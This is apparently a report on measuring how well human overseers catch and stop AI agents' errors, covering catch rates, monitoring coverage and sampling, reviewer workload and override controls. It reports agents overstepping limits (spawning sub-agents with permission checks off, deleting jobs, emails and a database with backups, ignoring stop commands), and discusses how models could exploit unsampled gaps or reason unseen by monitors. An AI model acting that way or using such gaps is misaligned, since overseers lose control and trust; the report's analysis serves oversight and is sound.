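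The gap can be much wider in specialist subjects. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, human experts score about 65 percent on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model of 2026 scores about 94 percent. Even an expert who correctly answered all 6 questions the model misses in every 100 would get 35 wrong that the model got right. So when only one of them is right, it is the model at least 85 percent of the time.

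The harm from a mistaken override depends on what the overseer is allowed to do. If they can only pause an action and ask for a second opinion, the mistake causes a delay. If they can substitute their own decision, such as a different drug dose, the assessor should subtract the harm done by bad overrides before giving any credit for good ones.

### Why last year's catch rate is too high

As models improve, they tend to stop making the errors that people catch easily. The remaining errors are harder to catch, so a reviewer's catch rate can fall even if the reviewer is as careful and skilled as before.

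Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 30 percent of subtle ones. In 1,000 tasks, last year's model made 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. This year's model makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones.

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors caught | 72 of 80 | 9 of 10 |
| Subtle errors caught | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All errors caught | 78 of 100 | 15 of 30 |
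| Catch rate | 78% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 22 | 15 |
| Risk-reduction factor | 4.5 | 2 |

The reviewer now deserves less than half the earlier credit. An assessor who kept using 78 percent would expect six or seven errors to get through, when the correct figure is 15. If the last obvious errors disappeared too, the catch rate would fall to 30 percent, and the factor by which review reduces errors would fall to 1.4. This selection effect adds to any loss of attention as errors become rarer.

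Research in physics gives some evidence that the mix of errors changes in this way. Chandra and colleagues describe the mistakes of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the second-best agent they tested, as subtle. In one, it used starting values from a relevant published paper instead of the ones the question specified. Weaker agents made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

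*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, compared 209 pairs of model answers, one in each pair given without software tools and the other with them. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. A reviewer who mainly redoes the arithmetic would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which sets agents whole research projects, GPT-6 Astra seldom failed because of a wrong calculation or a misunderstood concept. More often it missed key literature, supported its argument poorly or lacked physical intuition. A reviewer who didn't know the missing literature existed would not notice the omission.

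None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch each kind of error. They make it plausible that the catch rate falls, but an assessor can't use them to estimate by how much.

Training may strengthen the effect, because developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters mark down the errors they notice but sometimes reward the ones they miss. Shi and colleagues warn that poor supervision can reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good. The catch rate doesn't have to fall with every new model, though. If a new version made 90 percent fewer errors of both kinds in the example, the reviewer would still catch 78 percent of the remaining errors.

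An assessor can correct for the selection effect by measuring a separate catch rate for each kind of error, then weighting the rates by how often the new model makes each kind. This requires a sample of errors found by somebody other than the usual reviewers, for example through later failures or an expert audit. The reviewers' own records contain only the errors they caught, which makes errors look easier to spot than they are.

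### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on AI may also get worse at judging its work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed about one in five of the patients with adenomas whom they would previously have identified.

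That condition may not hold. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain some of the fall. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a plausible drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI, and it treats this one as an early signal. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in bowel cancer screening, also urges caution.

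A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

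| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Some inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result differs because those doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. If they are right, the loss is real but fades once people stop using the tool. Overseers of AI agents are more like the Polish doctors, since they work with AI every day and must sometimes judge a case without its help.

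Training with AI might even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with an AI tool went on to perform better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. But the study covered only six doctors.

Evidence from programming is less direct. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 962 outputs from AI tools. They called 82.2 percent perfect and found major errors in only 0.5 percent. The outputs may have been good, or the students may not have known enough to spot the errors. The World Economic Forum article, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without AI and cites pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. This is a sensible precaution, but the article has no data on how much practice an overseer of AI would need.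 A company could find out by having its overseers do some tasks without AI each quarter and recording whether their results get worse.

### When the model shows less of its reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a reviewer can read it to see where an answer came from. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a weakening of several properties that let people and monitors follow what a model is doing. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

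Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the institute's figures for competition mathematics. Earlier models could solve problems this way that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take the student up to about 40 minutes.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring models as they grow more intelligent.

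Suppose an agent asks permission to close 200 customer accounts as duplicates. If it recorded that it matched the accounts by surname and postcode, a reviewer will quickly realise that it may have confused members of the same family. Without that note, the reviewer has to open a sample of accounts and work out what the agent did. This takes longer, and the reviewer may pick only accounts that really are duplicates. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists ordinary mistakes among the things overseers need to detect, so losing such notes matters even if the agent is entirely honest.

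A catch rate that a company measured when reviewers could read a model's reasoning may overstate how many errors they will catch from a model that writes out less of its reasoning. The company should repeat the measurement with only the information its reviewers will actually have.

### When checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, a person can check an answer that they could never have produced. It is very hard to find two large prime numbers from their product, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to confirm the answer. If an agent's work can be checked this easily, its overseer can remain effective however capable the agent becomes.

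Mathematicians can get a similar advantage from formal proofs, in which a computer program checks every step. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, with 99 percent accuracy, with one that writes ten a year and supplies a formally verified proof for each. Its author would rely only on the second, because checking an ordinary research paper may be about as hard as writing it. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends heavily on its form.

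A person still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. A valid proof of the wrong theorem is no use, and neither is a test that leaves out an important requirement. Kaufman and colleagues studied assertions, which are small formal statements of this sort, and found that programmers accepted half of the wrong ones. An overseer can usually read a statement much faster than a whole proof or program, so the method does reduce the work. But many decisions about an agent's work, such as whether an email would mislead a customer, have no formal statement to check.

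Researchers have also tried to use AI to help people judge AI. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Later researchers trained models to point out faults in another model's work. Experiments with people gave mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two simpler forms of help, giving people a model's arguments for both possible answers and having a model guide their online research. It identified people's tendency to confirm what they already believe as a challenge for such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. An assessor should therefore give a company no credit for them until it has tested them on its own reviewers.

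AI tools look more promising when they direct a person to a particular fault. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code and found problems there that they thought a human reviewer would not have looked for. But the scientists couldn't always confirm these problems on their own. One had not read all the code and so couldn't be certain the AI was right, and another used a second AI tool to check.

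People can do well when they have a specific claim to check. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 26 of the errors and cleared the other three proofs, which the AI judge had faulted for leaving out a case the theorem didn't require. People who graded proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) also said AI summaries of possible problems made them faster and more accurate, though this was their own impression.

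The tools also make mistakes, and some resemble those of human reviewers. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and marked down unusual but correct solutions. Another, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), gave high marks to some solutions that looked complete but relied on a false central claim. It was built on OpenAI's o3 and misgraded 29 percent of o3's own solutions, compared with 17 to 23 percent of those from other models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of experiment designs that differed by one planted flaw and often failed to pick the sound one.

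The weakness with o3's solutions is a lack of independence. If a company builds its checking tool on the same model as the agent, the tool is more likely to miss the agent's errors. People are a more independent check. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini.

To keep that independence, a company could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or show them the evidence without the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw search results and evidence, but not the model's conclusion, were better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

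## Counting how much each overseer has to cover

Even an overseer who recognises every mistake can't stop the ones in actions they never examine. Coverage is the share of an AI system's consequential actions that an overseer examines before it is too late. It limits how much credit human intervention can receive as a safeguard. Suppose reviewers examine a quarter of an agent's consequential actions and catch every error they see. If errors are equally common in the unexamined actions, three-quarters of all errors still get through, and the risk-reduction factor is only 1.33. For a factor of 10, coverage must be at least 90 percent.

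### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, a company first lists every consequential action its agents took in, say, a week: deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions, code released. It then counts how many of these actions reached a person in time, and how many that person examined long enough to matter. Someone can set the minimum time by timing careful reviews of a sample of requests. The numbers below are invented.

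| Consequential actions in one week | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100% |
| Sent to a person for approval | 6,000 | 60% |
| Opened before the action took effect | 4,500 | 45% |
| Open for at least the minimum time | 1,500 | 15% |

The company's approval tool alone would show that reviewers had opened 4,500 of 6,000 requests, or 75 percent. Reviewers actually covered 15 percent at most, since a reviewer can leave a request open while doing something else. The company should also count the most harmful actions separately, because reviewers could cover 90 percent of all actions and still miss most payments.

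The list has to come from the systems the agents act on, such as database and payment logs, because an approval tool has no record of actions that bypassed it. In July, Anthropic missed the fourth case of unauthorised access at this stage because, to save time, it had let an AI agent's search decide which transcripts to scan. Anthropic could have examined every transcript on its list and still missed the case.

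### How many reviewers 200 agents need

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each asks for six approvals an hour. If a proper review takes two minutes, those 1,200 hourly requests would fully occupy 40 reviewers. Ten reviewers working without a pause could get through at most 300 an hour, or a quarter of them. If managers insist that the ten answer every request, they will have 30 seconds for each. The approval log will then show that a person approved every action, although nobody had time to review them properly.

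Hiring exactly 40 reviewers wouldn't be enough either, because requests arrive unevenly. Time that a reviewer loses in a quiet spell can't be used in the next busy one. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before one reviewer starts on a request:

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. For two-minute reviews the waits are:

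| Share of time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

A reviewer in charge of four of these agents gets 24 requests an hour and is busy 80 percent of the time. With a fifth agent, the reviewer is fully occupied and never clears a backlog. If an agent keeps running while its alert sits in the queue, the wait adds to the time needed to stop the agent.

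On the same assumptions, having 42 reviewers share one queue, instead of giving each an equal share of the requests, would cut the average wait from 40 minutes to about 40 seconds. But the next free reviewer may know nothing about the agent's task, so each review may take longer. The formula overstates the wait when agents stop work until someone answers, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. In that case, the shortage of reviewers leaves agents idle, which gives the company's managers a reason to press for faster approvals.

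Process engineers have long set limits on how many alarms an operator should get. EEMUA 191, an alarm-management guide published by an association of equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding. A reviewer who handles 30 approvals an hour gets one every two minutes. If each reviewer got only one request every ten minutes, the 200 agents would need 200 reviewers. This limit may be too strict for AI, since a plant operator has a process to run between alarms and an approver may have no other duties. But it suggests that the estimate of 40 reviewers is optimistic.

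### What people do when there are too many requests

The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were approving 93 percent of requests at the time, according to *the human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August.

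A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all requests. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading. However, people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting real code.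 Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, one would expect this drop within a session if approving had become a habit.

Many users had turned off some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and 43 percent had a rule that allowed any Python or similar program. Such a rule is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

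These figures allow a rough estimate of the protection that approval requests gave. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, ordinary users caught 13.6 percent of those they saw, and a quarter of sessions skipped checks, then users would catch about 10 percent of all dangerous commands. Catching that share would reduce risk by a factor of 1.1, before allowing for the automatic rules.

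Hospital staff behave similarly. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety alerts on their prescribing systems. Overriding them was often right, because many were irrelevant to the patient, but a clinician who dismisses nearly all alerts can easily dismiss an important one. Security teams can too. During the 2013 theft of about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, its security staff saw signs of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. A closed alert counts towards coverage only if the person who closed it investigated it well enough to judge it.

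### The agents that nobody was watching

Anthropic's August risk report describes an incident with zero oversight coverage, in which one of an employee's AI agents deleted computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started others with all permission requests turned off. Anthropic did not monitor those agents either, so staff learned of them only when one deleted the jobs.

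Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The gap in coverage meant that nobody could stop the deletion or later establish why it happened.

The approval tool's records would have shown nothing wrong, since these agents never asked for approval. The cluster's own log would have listed the deletions, so an assessor should start from such logs. Anthropic describes a similar case in which its automatic checks did cover the agent. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands and stopped them before they ran.

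In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. According to ai.rud.is, new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. By the end of the month, the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An assessor still needs to know which clusters and employees the monitoring does not cover.

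### When a company checks only a sample

Where Anthropic did monitor, it often checked only a sample. Mowshowitz quotes the rates from the August report. The company's AI monitors read all of the extended reasoning from its most common agent setups, but only a fraction of other traffic. If each action has the same independent chance of being sampled, the chance that a monitor reads at least one of a model's harmful attempts is:

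| Internal traffic | Sampled | At least one of 10 attempts | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| All traffic (not applied consistently) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Sampling can therefore support Anthropic's argument that a model which keeps trying will eventually get caught, but only if the sampling rate is high. It gives little protection against a single irreversible act. The monitor must also recognise an attempt when it reads one, so the real chances of catching one are lower than those in the table.

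The calculation fails if a model can tell which actions nobody samples. Anthropic acknowledged that a model aware enough of its situation could, in principle, predict some of these gaps in coverage. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output, however harmless it seems, a small random chance of review. No misbehavior would then be certain to escape review, though at very low rates a model could make many attempts before a monitor read one.

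### Passing only suspicious cases to people

The usual remedy for overload is an automated monitor that reads everything and sends people only what looks suspicious. Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 requests an hour in the earlier example are harmful. If a monitor flags 89 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 34 requests an hour. Ten people can spend ten minutes on each and still be busy less than 60 percent of the time.

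The load is now manageable, but about one harmful request an hour never reaches a reviewer. If reviewers reject 90 percent of the harmful requests they see, the monitor and the reviewers together stop 80 percent of all harmful requests, which reduces the number getting through by a factor of 5. Perfect reviewers could raise this only to 89 percent, a factor of about 9. Counting the monitor and reviewers as one safeguard avoids the mistake of multiplying a factor of 9 for the monitor by a separate factor of 10 for the reviewers and claiming 90.

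Additional filters further reduce the share of attacks that reach a person. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's second automated stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards real problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them. If a monitor flags 90 percent of attacks and the next filter keeps 45 percent of those, about 40 percent reach a person.

Outsiders need the figure for the whole monitoring process. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI notes that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI asks companies to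 publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, the share of simulated attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. With those numbers, an assessor could calculate coverage for a monitored system without relying on the company's description.

### Blind spots that people and monitors share

It might seem safer to have a person and a monitor each check everything, so that one catches what the other misses. Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands makes it possible to check this, because an automatic classifier judged the same commands as the testers. The published totals give this breakdown:

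| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands. Testers caught 6 of these, whereas they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110, a factor of less than 1.1. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on only 6 catches, but the commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

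Missing information may cause some shared blind spots. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic improved it mainly by supplying more context, such as whether a code repository was public. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed. A person who sees only the text of a command lacks the same context, so the command may look just as harmless to them. Companies can make the human check more independent by showing reviewers information that the monitor doesn't have.

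People can also undo a monitor's good decisions. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked. If every block had gone to a tester as an ordinary permission request, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89 percent to 13 percent. A request with a warning would probably get more attention than the ones in this test. Even so, an assessor should find out whether people can approve commands a monitor has blocked, and how often they do.

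### Setting limits and sorting actions by risk

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking people to approve fewer actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which the classifier sorts actions, allowing routine ones and blocking dangerous ones. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The software returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

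Some users sort their work in a similar way. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to, but goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. His approvals might count to some extent as a safeguard for the shared work, but his occasional checks on the parallel sessions would count for little.

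Sorting requests into tiers by risk could make the example with 200 agents workable. Suppose 5 percent of the 1,200 requests concern actions that would be seriously harmful or hard to reverse. Ten reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of those 60 requests and be busy 80 percent of the time. The other 1,140 would be checked automatically and would not count as having human oversight. This depends on sorting the requests correctly. If the rules put one in five serious actions in the routine tier, reviewers cover at most 80 percent of the serious actions, however carefully they work.

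A company also needs to limit the number of requests, or growth will use up the time it has set aside. Without tiers, ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each request and are busy 80 percent of the time can handle 240 an hour, enough for 40 agents. When the queue exceeds the limit, agents should wait. Automatically approving requests that nobody answered in time would remove coverage just when reviewers are busiest.

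Anthropic ran into such a limit with its training environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide on each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it froze changes for about a month to catch up. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings, so clearing the queue was not enough by itself. But freezing changes was the right response to the overload.

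Limits are harder to enforce when agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. It divides systems into three tiers by who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. A company that controls every agent can list their actions and slow them all down. Once its agents deal with other companies' agents, it can no longer do either for the whole system, so it can measure coverage only for its own part.

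Many developers would struggle to produce even that measurement. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. The developers used human oversight among other controls, but lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. An easy place to start is to count the requests each reviewer gets and the minutes each request needs. If the total time exceeds the reviewers' working hours, some of the company's human review isn't happening.

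## Checking that an override can still stop the harm

An overseer who catches a mistake must still be able to stop it. An override is any act by which an overseer halts or reverses what an AI system is doing. It prevents harm only if:

- the control works even when the system has malfunctioned;
- the overseer has the authority to use it;
- the overseer is willing to bear the cost of a false alarm; and
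- the harm has not yet become irreversible.

### A control that works and a person who will use it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, could not stop an AI agent by telling it to stop. She had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email inbox and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it kept trying to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. PC Gamer quotes Yue as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

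Yue's commands failed because they went through the agent, just as an alarm fails if it runs through the control system that has broken down. Shutting down the program on its host computer worked because that didn't depend on the agent. An assessor should therefore ask the company to demonstrate its stop control on an agent that ignores messages. The overseer should use the control from wherever they would really be, including at home at night. The test should also show whether the control stops queued commands and any other agents the first one has started.

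An override takes longer when the person using it lacks the authority to act alone. If an engineer decides to stop an agent after 11 minutes but must get permission from a manager who takes 15 minutes to answer, the override takes 26 minutes. A company can avoid this delay by naming in advance the people who may stop each agent without asking.

Overseers must also be willing to stop an agent before they are sure that something is wrong. Suppose a needless stop costs $1,000 in lost work, and failing to stop a real failure costs $1 million. If *p* is the probability that the failure is real, stopping is worthwhile when

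*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000

This holds for any *p* above about 0.1 percent, so the overseer should press stop even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. But an overseer who expects colleagues to resent false alarms may wait for much stronger evidence. An assessor can check how often staff have stopped an agent, how many of those stops were needless and how managers reacted. If staff have never stopped an agent needlessly, they are probably waiting too long.

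### Sorting actions by who can undo them and how fast they spread

Some actions leave no time for an override. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, also wiped the backups with the same command to the company's cloud provider. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but the disruption to customers lasted more than 30 hours.

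The backups were poor protection because one command could destroy them along with the original. A backup makes an agent's action reversible only if the agent can't reach the backup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about much larger disasters. It analyses prevention and recovery separately but warns that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

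A company can sort its agents' actions by who could undo each one and how far the harm would spread while a person was responding.

| | Harm spreads slowly | Harm spreads faster than a person can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo it alone | Editing an internal report | Renaming a million files that have a separate backup |
| The company needs outsiders to undo it | Paying one supplier twice | Making thousands of share trades, or sending customers a faulty update |
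| Nobody can undo it | Deleting a few old records a day, with no backup | Publishing customers' medical records |

Human intervention after an action has begun can count as a safeguard against slow harms if the overseer notices in time. For fast harms, an automatic control has to limit the damage before the overseer steps in. Publishing medical records or emailing them to an outsider requires a block or a person's approval beforehand.

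The same action can belong in different cells, depending on its scale and what the agent can reach. Deleting one customer's account by mistake may lead to a short conversation with that customer, but deleting every account may end the business. The company should therefore sort each type of action by the worst version the agent's permissions allow.

### What Knight Capital's staff did for 45 minutes

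The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an override failed at the trading firm Knight Capital even though senior staff could see the damage growing. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code. Knight had since moved the part that counted how much of a customer's order was complete, so the old code, once activated, kept sending orders without end.

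The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error in the order router. It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted before the opening, when the firm could still have prevented the entire loss.

The faulty server received 212 customer orders when trading began at 9:30. It sent millions of orders to the market, and these produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise any automatic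 alert, and it gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too. After about 45 minutes the firm stopped the orders. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million and also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

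The technicians could stop the losses by disconnecting the router but, according to the SEC, they lacked clear guidance on when to do so. A needless disconnection would also have been expensive for a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight needed a rule, agreed before the emergency, that once unexplained positions passed a certain size, staff would disconnect the router before diagnosing the problem.

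### A faulty update that spread faster than its recall

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update faster than many overseers would have, but too late for millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update reached the 8.5 million Windows computers that crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts them at less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

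Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't restart the ones that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes repairs that people first made by hand, with automated methods added on 22 July. More than 97 percent of the affected type of software was running again by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Stopping the cause took little more than an hour, but recovery took up to ten days. An assessor who checked only how fast the company can withdraw an update would miss most of the harm.

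### How an automated car stops when the driver doesn't respond

When people may be too slow, other industries build machines that limit the harm without them. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a clear example. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over. The car handles a driver who may not respond in five steps:

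1. **It checks that the driver is available.** The car must find at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning at most, it asks the driver to take over. It also asks if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt.
2. **It makes the request.** If the car detects a problem it can't handle, it asks at once and turns off any films or games on its built-in screens. For an event it can foresee, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds.
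3. **It waits, but keeps driving.** The car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds.
4. **It stops by itself.** If the driver still hasn't taken over after at least 10 seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must aim for the least dangerous stopping place it can reach. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.
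5. **It stays stopped.** The car may not move off again until a person drives it away, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds it waits for the driver to take over. Braking at the normal maximum takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car doesn't slow down while it waits, it must therefore drive itself safely for more than 500 metres. Most drivers would take over well within the 10 seconds, but the car must stop even if the driver is unconscious, so the safeguard to count is the car's ability to stop itself. The driver's response mainly avoids an unnecessary stop on a busy road.

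If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or steers without waiting for a person to act, and it may delay the driver's attempt to switch the system off until the danger has passed. British nuclear guidance similarly protects working safety systems from their operators.

In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules for cars with no driver who can be asked to take over, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must now make the whole safety argument for the automated system. It must also keep monitoring and reporting how its vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

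### Trading halts and order limits

Exchanges use automatic pauses to give traders time to react. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a widely traded contract based on the S&P 500 share index fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange operator CME automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised.

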